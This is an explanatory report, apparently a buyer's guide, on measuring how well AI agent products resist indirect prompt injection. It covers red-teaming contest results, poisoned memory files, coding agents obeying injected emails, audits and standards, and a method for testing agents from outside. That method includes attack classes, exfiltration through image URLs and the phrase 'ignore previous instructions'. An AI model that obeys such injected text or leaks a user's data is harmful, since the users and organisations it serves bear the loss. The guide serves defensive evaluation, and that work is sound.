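Attacks that beat more resistant models were more likely to work on other models. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 percent worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model may therefore be able to use it widely, and developers can't assume a less popular model is safe because nobody targets it. A test made from attacks on weak models will also make a strong model look more secure than it is.

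Some attacks needed only small changes to work on many targets. One family of 63 texts told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This fits Damianakis and Psounis's view that successful attackers reuse a few strategies.

### Who paid for the contest

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and several model providers sponsored the contest. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic proposed the contest, and attacks on its three models had some of the lowest success rates, which is a reason to look closely at the method. Participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't deliberately favour one, and most models attracted 130 to 160 attackers. The sponsors could still have influenced the results through the choice of scenarios.

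Gray Swan gave each participating provider the attacks on its own models. Providers can use these attacks to strengthen their models, but they may then do better in later contests partly because they have seen similar attacks. Gray Swan has tried to limit this advantage by writing new scenarios for each round. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

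An earlier contest, in March and April 2025, covered 22 models and allowed both direct and indirect attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the contest's sponsors, and Gray Swan puts the prize pool at $171,800. The 2026 paper covers fewer models, but it is more informative about products that read email from strangers because it covers only indirect injection.

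The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which calls prompt injection "agent hijacking", helped with the analysis and received data from the contest to improve its own tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also cites the agency's earlier evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers could more easily make these models send phishing emails, run malware and give away login credentials than leading US models. Because CAISI is a US government body comparing foreign models with domestic ones, independent replication would be welcome. The contest results are consistent with its finding, though, since participants beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced.

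### What a contest between models leaves out

Dziemian and colleagues wanted to compare the models, so they asked providers to switch off filters and other safeguards. They also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker has to guess what a stranger's assistant is doing. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to measure security in real deployments.

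A product can be more vulnerable than the rates indicate, because it adds weaknesses of its own. For example, no scenario could show that Microsoft's approved Teams service would forward stolen data to any address. Many agents also reload files of notes and standing instructions in later sessions, so an attacker who gets text into one of these files can influence the agent long after the first task.

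*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an agent that uses such files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 47 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the file. In the contest, only 1.0 percent of attempts against the same model succeeded. The rates aren't directly comparable because the contest counted every attempt, however clumsy, while *AutoRedClaw* used a prepared set of 30 attacks per file. But a model may also be more likely to obey text that the product presents as its own instructions, and the developer decides where that text goes.

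The same researchers tried 30 ordinary injections on two complete coding agents. Seven succeeded against OpenAI's Codex and five against Claude Code. A difference of two is too small to rank the products, and Claude Code also completed noticeably less of its legitimate work. But both products, as shipped, still followed some injections in emails, files and web pages.

A well-tested product should have results like these for the product itself, including the version and settings tested, the number of attempts and the failures. If a product has been neglected, its developer may have only a score for the model inside it. Gray Swan's new bounty against production harnesses could provide product-level results for more products, if Gray Swan publishes them separately for each one.

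### Permission to test

Outsiders could fill many of these gaps if they were free to attack any product. Suppose a researcher wants to test the inbox assistant. One company ships the assistant, another may run the model and a third hosts the mailbox. Each has its own terms of service, and a company that objects to the test can close the researcher's account. The legal risk can be more serious, because laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

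Anthropic's bounty policy offers good-faith researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against those who follow its rules. Researchers may attack only their own accounts. They must avoid other people's data, go no further than necessary to prove the flaw, and keep it secret until Anthropic gives written permission to disclose it. Anthropic sets no deadline for giving that permission, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

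The promise binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies run, even those at an Anthropic web address. OpenAI requires anyone who tests connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the terms of those tools' providers. So a researcher could have OpenAI's permission to plant an injection in a mailbox and still break the email provider's rules.

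HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, calls its standard safe-harbour wording the "gold standard". It lists the reporting programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026 as covered by that standard. In its record for the current bounty, the entries for that standard and for AI research are both blank. A blank entry doesn't cancel the promise in Anthropic's own policy, but researchers should read that policy rather than assume the old terms still apply.

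Even a generous safe harbour may not cover the tests customers most need. Anthropic presumes good faith when the sole purpose of the work is to find vulnerabilities and report them to the company, and it tells researchers not to disrupt its systems with tools that generate a lot of traffic. Those terms suit someone looking for one flaw, but measuring how often attacks succeed can take thousands of attempts, and a customer choosing between two products is testing to compare them, not to report a bug. A customer planning such a test should first get written permission from the developer and from any other company whose systems the test will involve.

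## What certificates, audits and legal duties prove

A customer who lacks the permission or the staff to test a product usually has to judge it from documents. A company that wants the inbox assistant for its employees might ask the developer about security and receive an auditor's report, a certificate and a one-page letter from a testing firm. All three can be genuine even if nobody has ever sent the assistant a malicious email.

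### Four documents a buyer may receive

The table compares four documents that developers show to buyers. The last, AIUC-1, is a new certification scheme for AI agents.

| Document | Who checks | What they check | How often | Must anyone attack the LLM feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm | The company's security controls, against criteria from the US accountants' institute | Usually yearly, covering the previous 3 to 12 months | No |
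| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages AI, against an international standard | Every three years, with yearly check-ups | No |
| Penetration-test letter | A security firm hired by the developer | Whatever the two agree on | Whenever the developer orders a test | Only if they agree on it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An audit firm | The agent itself, against the scheme's list of safeguards | Yearly, with tests every quarter | Yes |

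In a SOC 2 report, the developer's managers describe their system and the controls that protect it, such as a rule that two people must approve each code change. An auditor then gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way to check controls but don't require it.

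A buyer should look for the assistant by name in the managers' description, which won't include a feature launched after the audit period. The auditor may also have left out the controls of outside suppliers, which may include the model provider. The report is still useful for other risks, such as whether the developer limits which employees can read customers' mail. A leak through an employee can hurt a customer as much as a leak through an injection.

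An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is even less direct evidence about the product. Zeltser points out that it covers the management system around an agent (policies, responsibilities and regular reviews), not the agent itself. A company could follow its process carefully, decide that the risk of prompt injection is acceptable, and keep its certificate.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the buyer wants to know. It has more than 50 safeguards in six domains, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the scheme's consortium. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the security domain involves adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection. The certification body behind BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also promises to combine adversarial testing with an audit.

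Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the yearly audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest. Suppose an assistant passes its audit in January and the developer switches to a cheaper model in February. The certificate stays on the developer's website all year, even though the audit tested the old model. Only the April retest can show how the new model performs. Zeltser also notes that developers can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains with documents alone.

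The auditor's independence matters too. The audit firm Sensiba offers on its *AIUC-1 Certification Services* page to help organisations "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents, and describes itself as provisionally accredited. A firm that advises a developer on its safeguards and then certifies them is partly judging its own advice. The buyer can ask whether the same people did both jobs.

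Even when the agent has passed, a buyer needs the test report and should ask the same questions about it as about a provider's system card.

### Reading a penetration-test letter

After a penetration test, the testers give the developer a full report and a short letter for customers. The developer usually keeps the report confidential because it explains how to repeat the attacks. A typical letter might read: "In May 2026 we tested the company's platform against the OWASP Top 10. No critical issues remain open." The table shows how little a buyer learns from such a letter and what a better one for the inbox assistant could contain. Both letters are invented.

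| Fact | Typical letter | Informative letter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The platform" | The assistant's reading and sending of email, with injections placed in messages and attachments |
| Dates | May 2026 | 4 to 15 May 2026 |
| Version | — | Release 3.2, with the model's exact name and the safeguards that were on |
| Work | — | Ten days, six of them on the assistant, with 900 injection attempts that the testers adapted as they went |
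| Access | — | Two test accounts, the system prompt and the list of tools, but no source code |
| Findings | No critical issues open | One high, three medium and four low |
| Retest | — | On 8 June, the testers confirmed fixes for all but one medium finding |
| Not tested | — | Calendar invitations and the mobile app |

The scope is the first thing to check. Sectricity (2026), a testing firm, says that standard penetration tests don't cover prompt injection, so the specialists behind the typical letter may have spent ten days testing the login page and the database, and done it well, without testing for prompt injection. Sectricity sells both AI tests and ordinary ones, so it gains from this distinction, but the distinction is real, because sending database code to a login form doesn't show how the assistant handles instructions hidden in a newsletter.

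"The OWASP Top 10" is also ambiguous. OWASP publishes separate lists for web applications, LLM applications and agents. The numbering of the LLM list changed in August 2026, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing software. LLM06 used to mean excessive agency, which is giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. It now means unbounded consumption, which is letting someone run up huge computing bills. A letter that reports "no LLM06 findings" without the list's year could refer to either risk.

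The number of days affects how much a clean result is worth. In the earlier example about bug bounties, ten days without a finding raised a buyer's confidence that the product was hardened from 50 to 89 percent. If the testers had the same daily odds of finding a flaw but spent only half a day on the assistant, the chances of finding nothing are

0.99^0.5 = 0.995 for the hardened product, and 0.80^0.5 = 0.894 for the neglected one,

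and the buyer's confidence rises to only 53 percent. The letter could truthfully report "a ten-day test" in both cases.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the testers had more access. A real attacker has months to work out which tools the assistant has. A tester has less time, but one who receives a list of the tools at the start can spend the whole test attacking.

The phrase "no critical issues remain open" could mean that the testers found none, that they found some and the developer fixed them, or that they rated a successful injection as medium because the victim first had to ask for a summary. A count of findings by severity, with a line describing each, would show which. Readers also need to know what the retest covered. If the testers only sent the original email again, the developer could have passed by blocking its exact wording. Microsoft's experience with Copilot shows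 why they should also try a different link format.

Respan recommends listing whatever the testers didn't reach as untested, not as a pass. It adds that a strong result covers one run with one scope and one budget. A developer also chooses which letters to show, so a buyer should ask for the most recent one. If the assistant will handle sensitive mail, the buyer should also offer to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full report.

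### Advice and testable requirements

Developers often claim to follow a standard. For some standards an outsider could check this, but others only advise.

OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications is advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped from its usual first place to outside the top ten in the 2026 edition if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. According to Respan, the project sorted 6,639 incidents, which counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest.

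OWASP says few successful injection attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to defend against them. That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if few criminals were trying, if victims never noticed, or if vendors fixed flaws without publishing them, as three vendors did with Aonan Guan's attacks on their GitHub agents. Injection's first place on the list therefore reflects what practitioners worry about and can't show how often products fail.

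OWASP sensibly tells developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through and to limit what the model can then do. But the OWASP Top 10 is an awareness list that no one can pass or fail, so a developer who claims to follow it commits to very little.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements for checking AI systems, divided into three levels. OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific requirements when they evaluate a vendor. Level 1 is for every AI system and level 2 is for systems that customers use or that process personal data, so the inbox assistant should meet level 2. A developer that claims to meet level 2 should be able to show evidence for each requirement.

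A requirement can be testable and still weak. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a Japanese translation of the chapter on adversarial robustness that may differ from the final version, requires the checker to verify that the developer keeps a suite of red-team prompts under version control and runs it on every model update or release. An auditor can confirm that in an hour from the developer's records. But a fixed list of old attacks would meet this requirement, and nearly every defence studied by Nasr and colleagues had looked good on that kind of test.

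*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by the European standards body ETSI as EN 304 223, uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for what it is advised to do. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has almost the same provisions. Both name indirect prompt injection only in their introductions, as a reason for having the document. The table shows the provisions most relevant to indirect prompt injection.

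| To conform, an organisation must | ETSI only recommends that it |
|---|---|
| Test the system before release as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Give the system only the permissions its function needs | Share test findings with the organisation that deploys the system |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Test again after a major update, as if it were a new version |
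| Tell users about threats that the developer can't resolve | Describe those threats in detail and suggest what to do about them |

A developer could meet ETSI's testing requirement by having its own staff test the assistant once and keeping the results private. ETSI also requires developers to design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", and its definition of such attacks covers prompt injection. But it doesn't specify a success rate or number of attempts, so a tester can't say when a product has failed.

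The requirement on permissions is much more useful because an outsider can check it. For instance, a customer can see whether a summariser has a tool for sending email. The duty to pass on unresolved threats is also useful. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a developer that claims to conform should already have warned its customers about it in writing. A buyer can ask for that warning and has reason to doubt the claim if the developer can't produce it.

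Under ETSI's definitions, a company that deploys somebody else's assistant in its own systems also has duties. It must test the assistant before deployment, with the developer's support, and tell its employees before the model changes. The company can cite these duties when asking the developer for help with testing and advance notice of model updates.

A month after its baseline standard, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing, and published a method for continuous, automated checks. But its baseline makes retesting after a major update optional. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* has a similar gap, since agencies must test for incorrect or harmful inputs but only "should" carry out red teaming.

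In August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure agents. Neither document set a requirement that buyers could hold a product to.

### Which laws reach an ordinary product

Of these laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to harden products against prompt injection. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, but doesn't name prompt injection.

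The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include an assistant that filters job applications, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses in Annex III, but not one that summarises email. An applicant who hides white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first is a third party trying to alter the system's output, which Article 15(5) covers. Whether the duty covers a model's weakness therefore depends on the product that uses the model.

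The duty also does not apply yet. According to Sectricity, the deadlines under the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Synack, which sells security testing, argues in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* that developers will have to show that their systems withstand real attacks, and that governance documents alone won't be enough. That is a reasonable reading of the Act's aim, but the Act requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and sets no maximum attack success rate. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, developers assess their own conformity, so no outsider has to attack the system before it goes on sale.

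The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU, including browsers and coding tools that customers install. It also covers the developer's own remote services if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. It generally doesn't cover services that run entirely on a website, so an inbox assistant with a desktop app may be covered while one that runs only in the browser is not.

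Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. They must also inform affected users. A prompt injection flaw can count, but only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it. By Microsoft's account, EchoLeak would not have met that condition. The reports aren't public, so a buyer can't look up a product's record. The Act's broader duties on secure design apply from 11 December 2027.

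The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies to the inbox assistant. It requires companies that process personal data to protect it appropriately and to test their protections regularly. If an injection leaks customers' mail, the company responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. But the regulation doesn't specify what kind of testing is appropriate for an LLM, and companies don't have to publish the results.

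US state measures on audits, such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They don't cover a small firm that buys access to such a model and builds an inbox assistant on it. The firm may still learn something about its provider from an audit of that provider. But the audit can't show whether the assistant's own code allows passwords to be stolen, because that code belongs to the firm.

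So a developer of an ordinary email assistant has to protect personal data and may have to report attacks that criminals have already carried out. None of these laws requires it to publish how well its product resists prompt injection.

### Should developers have to publish their results?

A duty to publish test results would help to fix a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, because customers could recognise a hardened assistant and pay more for it. Developers may also bear only a small share of the harm from a leak. A bad published result would give them more reason to spend on prevention, because they would lose sales before any leak happened. Voluntary publication has been patchy, as VentureBeat's comparison of four big companies showed.

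Small developers can fairly object to the cost. Suppose a proper test costs $30,000 a year and the inbox assistant sells for $12 a month. With 100,000 customers, the test costs 0.2 percent of revenue. With 500 customers, it costs 42 percent, and the developer would probably give up or buy a worse test. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, but attackers target small firms too, and a small firm's assistant can read just as much of a customer's mail. It would be better to base exemptions on what the product can do. A summariser that can't send anything out could be exempt whatever the size of its developer.

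Box-ticking is harder to avoid. If the law requires a test without saying how hard the attacker must try, many developers will run a fixed list of old attacks and publish an attack success rate near zero, but if it names a particular test, developers will train their models for it. Had a law named OpenAI's old connectors test, developers would still be reporting excellent scores on it, although OpenAI has dropped it. Comparing results from different tests, like those for GPT-5.6 Sol, would also be misleading.

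This objection counts against setting a pass mark more than against requiring disclosure. The law could make developers publish the test conditions, such as the number of attempts, alongside the result. A developer that ran a weak test would have to disclose that. Many customers wouldn't understand the details, but large buyers and reviewers would, and others could rely on their assessments.

How much publishing test results helps attackers depends on what developers publish. An attacker who reads that "testers broke 9 of 40 email scenarios within 100 attempts" learns that the product is worth trying. A working attack email would let someone with no skill steal data the same day. Providers already publish success rates without publishing the attacks. A public ranking could still steer criminals towards the weakest products, and users of those products would be at greater risk until they switched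 or the developer fixed the flaws. But anyone can find a weak product by opening an account and experimenting, so secrecy keeps customers uninformed more reliably than it does attackers.

On balance, the objections justify narrowing the duty to disclose, not dropping it. Developers would have to disclose test conditions and results, but not unfixed attacks, for products that read strangers' text and can send data or take actions. It is uncertain whether this would make products safer, because it works only if enough buyers act on the results. Without waiting for a law, a large customer can write the same terms into its contract and require a new test whenever the developer changes the model.

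## How to test a product from outside and reach a judgement

A customer too small to negotiate such terms can still test the product. VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own injection test before an agent goes live, because developers test with their own prompts in their own environments, and to fail any product that exceeds a set threshold. A few days of testing can reveal serious faults and answer questions that a certificate leaves open, but can't prove that a product is secure.

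### Permission, accounts and dummy data

The tester should first get written permission from every company whose systems the test will use. Every account in the test should belong to the tester. Testing the inbox assistant requires three accounts: a mailbox for it to manage, an outside address to send attacks from, and a second outside address to receive anything it leaks.

The mailbox should hold only invented mail, and its contact list should contain no real people, because a successful injection might make the product email them. The tester then plants a few fake secrets, such as a password-reset code and a salary figure. Each should be unique, so that if one turns up at the receiving address, the tester knows which email it came from.

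*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) provides a good model for testing a product from outside. The researchers ran the OpenClaw agent on their own server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a folder of dummy files, and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum. Because the services were real, they could check whether an email had actually gone out.

### Listing what the product can do

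The tester next lists what the product reads, what it can reach, and how data could leave. For the inbox assistant, the lists might look like this:

| Text from strangers | Data within reach | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | The whole mailbox | Sending, replying and forwarding |
| Calendar invitations | Calendar and contacts | Guests invited to an event |
| Web pages linked from emails | Files in connected storage | Images and links whose addresses carry data |

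Each channel needs its own tests. Zhao and colleagues tried 169 attacks on OpenClaw with each of five models. Between 2 and 20 percent of the email attacks worked, depending on the model, but all 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. OpenClaw had been giving group members' messages the same label as its own user's messages when it passed them to the model. A tester who sent only emails to OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 would have seen one attack in 50 succeed and missed the weakness in group chats.

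### Checks that need no attack

Some of the most informative checks use only ordinary requests. The screen where a user connects a mailbox usually lists the permissions the product would receive. If the list for a summariser includes permission to send mail, the tester can refuse that permission and see whether the summaries still work.

Defaults are easiest to check on a new account, before anyone changes the settings. The tester should also check each way of starting the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents from public information, describes agents from the software company HubSpot that require approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

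To check confirmation steps, the tester asks the assistant to email the receiving address and notes whether it requests approval first. The approval box should show the actual recipient and the full message. The tester then repeats the check for forwarding, deleting and inviting guests, because an approval rule may cover only some actions. The Index found four browser agents that asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

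To test whether a product blocks outside destinations, the tester can ask the assistant to show an image from a website the tester controls, then check the site's log for a request. If there is one, an injection may be able to cause the same request and put stolen text in the address. If there isn't, the model may have declined to show the image, and an injection might still cause it to do so. Or the product's code may have blocked the image, which the browser's developer tools will often show. Code that blocks an image even when the user asks for it will also block it when an injection triggers the request.

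Some products apply stricter rules once the assistant has read untrusted text, as FIDES does. If a request works in an empty conversation, the tester should try it again after the assistant has opened an email from a stranger.

### Harmless goals with clear proof

Test attacks need harmless goals whose success can be checked unambiguously. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest with a simulated email assistant in which 839 people took part. On most levels, contestants had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a fixed address. On the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the invented mailbox, so success showed that the attack could steal data. A program checked that the recipient and text matched exactly.

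An outsider usually can't see a product's tool calls but can see what reaches the receiving address. For the inbox assistant, the attack goals could be to send an agreed word to that address, to send the planted reset code there, and to leave a planted complaint out of a summary. The tester should report the results for each goal separately. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* averaged success rates across five attack goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average was 57 percent, which hid large differences between the goals in both success and harm.

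Clear proof matters because automatic scoring can go badly wrong. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a scoring program reported many successful attacks that turned out to be refusals quoting the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that common text-matching scorers flag about 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless responses. If 2 percent of attempts really succeed, the share of flagged attempts that are real is

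(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 0.058, or about 6 percent.

An email that arrives at the receiving address is much better evidence. The tester should also run each task without an injection, because an assistant that would have sent the email anyway has not been hijacked.

The assistant's own account of what happened is unreliable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, agents rarely refused an injection explicitly. A user who sees no warning therefore can't conclude that there was no attack.

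### Covering the known techniques

A tester could send 1,000 rewordings of "ignore previous instructions" and learn very little. Damianakis and Psounis suggest measuring coverage by kinds of attack instead of by the number of prompts. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections into six classes by which part of the text the attacker changes to get the model to comply. The classes contain 34 techniques, which are divided into 131 narrower ones.

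| Class | What the attacker changes | What a test email might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Add a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitate a system notice or a tool's result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Encode the instruction or put it in another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claim that a manager has approved the action |
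| Scenario framing | The situation | Present the action as part of a simulation |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Demand a format that leaves no room to refuse |

Several benchmarks that developers use to evaluate defences, including AgentDojo, cover only two to four of these classes. Attackers who face a working defence use a different mix. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack texts from the LLMail-Inject contest and found obfuscation in 69 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of texts from ordinary benchmarks. Structural spoofing and social engineering were also about twice as common in the contest. Testers should therefore make extra attempts with these three classes, and should combine classes in some test emails, as most attacks do.

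PIAtlas doesn't cover how the text reaches the model. In many of the 13 real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, the wording was plain but the delivery was clever, such as a hidden comment or an image that carried data out. The tester should therefore try every class through every channel. Six classes and three channels give 18 combinations, and 17 attempts at each make 306 in total. Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet shown that this method finds flaws faster than unguided testing, but a tester can use it to see which kinds of attack are still untried.

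### Repeating, varying and recording

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a product resists prompt injection. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

Changing the attack can matter even more. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then measured them on other tasks they had set aside. The best existing attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81 percent. An outsider can divide tasks in the same way. If the tester measures an attack only on the tasks used to write it, the result may not apply to other users' tasks.

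How an attempt fails suggests what to change. If a filter removed the email, the tester can disguise the instruction. If the assistant mentioned the instruction in its summary but didn't act on it, the email may need to give the assistant a better reason to comply. If an approval box stopped the message, the tester can look for another way to send it. This takes repeated attempts. In the LLMail-Inject contest, beating a language model that screened emails for injections took five to six times as many attempts as beating the text classifiers.

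For every attempt, the tester should record the date, the product's version and plan, the model's name if the product shows it, the settings, the exact text and the result. Technical failures such as timeouts should be listed separately, because they don't show that the product resisted the injection. *PACE* (2026) excludes a result from its main table if more than 5 percent of the runs failed for technical reasons.

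### How many clean attempts are enough

The calculation for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios also works in reverse and gives the number of clean attempts, n, that a tester needs. To rule out a success rate of p with 95 percent confidence, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 5 percent, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Time at one minute each |
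|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | half an hour |
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 25 hours |

One person can therefore rule out a 1 percent attack success rate in a day, but ruling out 0.2 percent takes a team or a program. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that even at 1 percent, an attacker has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

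The formula requires independent attempts, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Suppose an assistant always obeys injections in 5 percent of situations and never in the rest. A tester who makes 300 attempts, each in a different situation, will almost certainly find the weakness, but one who tries ten situations 30 times each has a 60 percent chance of missing it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as two separate cases. A test report should therefore give the number of situations as well as the number of attempts.

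If some attempts succeed, the tester can calculate a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate. One success in 50 email attacks on Opus 4.6 gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 10.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that intervals and repeated runs would have made the uncertainty in their results clearer.

### Why a clean list doesn't rule out an adaptive attacker

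In the formula, p is the success rate of attacks like the ones the tester tried. An adaptive attacker keeps searching for an attack that works much better. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible wordings works every time. A tester who picks 299 wordings at random has a 99.7 percent chance of picking none that work, but an attacker who finds one can use it on every customer.

Trying more attacks from the same list doesn't solve this. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence never proves it robust, so testers should report their hours, skills and access with the result. Readers can then weigh a claim such as "Two experienced people attacked the assistant for four days and got nothing out."

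### Reporting faults and testing again

If an attack works, the tester should privately give the developer the exact steps and settings, and allow time for a fix before publishing anything. After the fix, the tester should try the original attack again, along with variations in wording, format and channel.

After the model changes, the tester should repeat all the tests. After smaller updates, the tester may only need to repeat the checks on permissions, approvals and destinations, along with a sample of the attacks.

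### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

Testing gives direct evidence about the product but little about the developer's effort, for which an outsider has to rely on indirect signs. A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should count:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the sign if the developer tested / chance of seeing it if the developer did not.

"Tested" here means the developer had somebody attack the product adaptively before release. The odds that a product was tested, given the sign, are the odds before seeing the sign multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

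Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a product was tested, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The buyer also thinks that 40 percent of developers who test would publish results from adaptive attacks on each surface, and that 5 percent of the others would publish something that looks the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8. If the developer publishes such results, the odds rise to 3.43, which is a probability of about 77 percent.

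If the developer publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, and the buyer's belief that the product has been hardened falls only to about 21 percent. The drop is small because most developers would publish nothing whether or not they had hardened the product.

These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the little evidence there is. They imply that about 15.5 percent of developers would publish, and in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, five of 30 agents, or 17 percent, had any internal safety results. This is a loose check because those results cover all kinds of safety. The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting belief: a buyer who began at 10 percent would reach only 47 percent after seeing the published results.

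Buyers can multiply the ratios for several signs only if each sign adds new information. If a developer's published results and its penetration-test letter describe the same test, the two should count as roughly one sign.

### Why costly and checkable signs count for more

Any developer can easily say "we take prompt injection seriously," so the statement is weak evidence of testing. If 90 percent of developers who test would publish it, and 80 percent of those who don't, its likelihood ratio is 1.125, and it raises the probability that a developer tests from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

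Publishing results from adaptive attacks on each surface is much more expensive, because the developer has to pay for the tests. It also risks showing bad numbers to customers and competitors. A developer that has done no testing will therefore find it hard to imitate. Anthropic took that risk when it published Opus 4.8's poor browser results, and VentureBeat credited the company for doing so.

A claim that takes little effort to make can still be strong evidence if customers can check it. A developer can write "Our code never loads images from outside sites" in a minute, but if it is false, a customer with a website can disprove it almost as quickly. A developer who knows that the claim is false therefore has good reason not to make it.

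Vague signs are weaker evidence because many developers can offer them. The Index found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, so having one doesn't distinguish a developer from most others. A record of bounties paid for prompt injection reports would be stronger evidence. HubSpot's claim that a named firm ran a penetration test falls in between. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, but a customer could ask to see them.

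### A worked judgement

Suppose a 40-person accounting firm is considering Heron, a fictional email assistant that summarises mail, drafts replies and reads calendars. The firm has a trial account and permission to test it.

To judge effort, the firm starts with a 30 percent probability that Heron's developer tested it adaptively. The developer publishes no adaptive results, which lowers the probability to 21 percent. But its bug bounty covers injections in email, and two researchers have described being paid for finding them. The firm guesses that it would see this evidence for 50 percent of developers who test adaptively and 10 percent of those who don't. That is a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability to about 58 percent.

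To measure resistance, the firm makes 306 attempts with known techniques, covering all six classes through emails, attachments and calendar invitations, and none succeeds. A tester then spends two days adapting the attacks that came closest. The best one, a calendar invitation, makes Heron leave a client's complaint out of its summary in 3 of 20 tasks that the tester had set aside, or 15 percent (95 percent interval about 5 to 36 percent). Heron seems to meet the known-attack standard, but it does badly against an attacker who has two days to adapt attacks.

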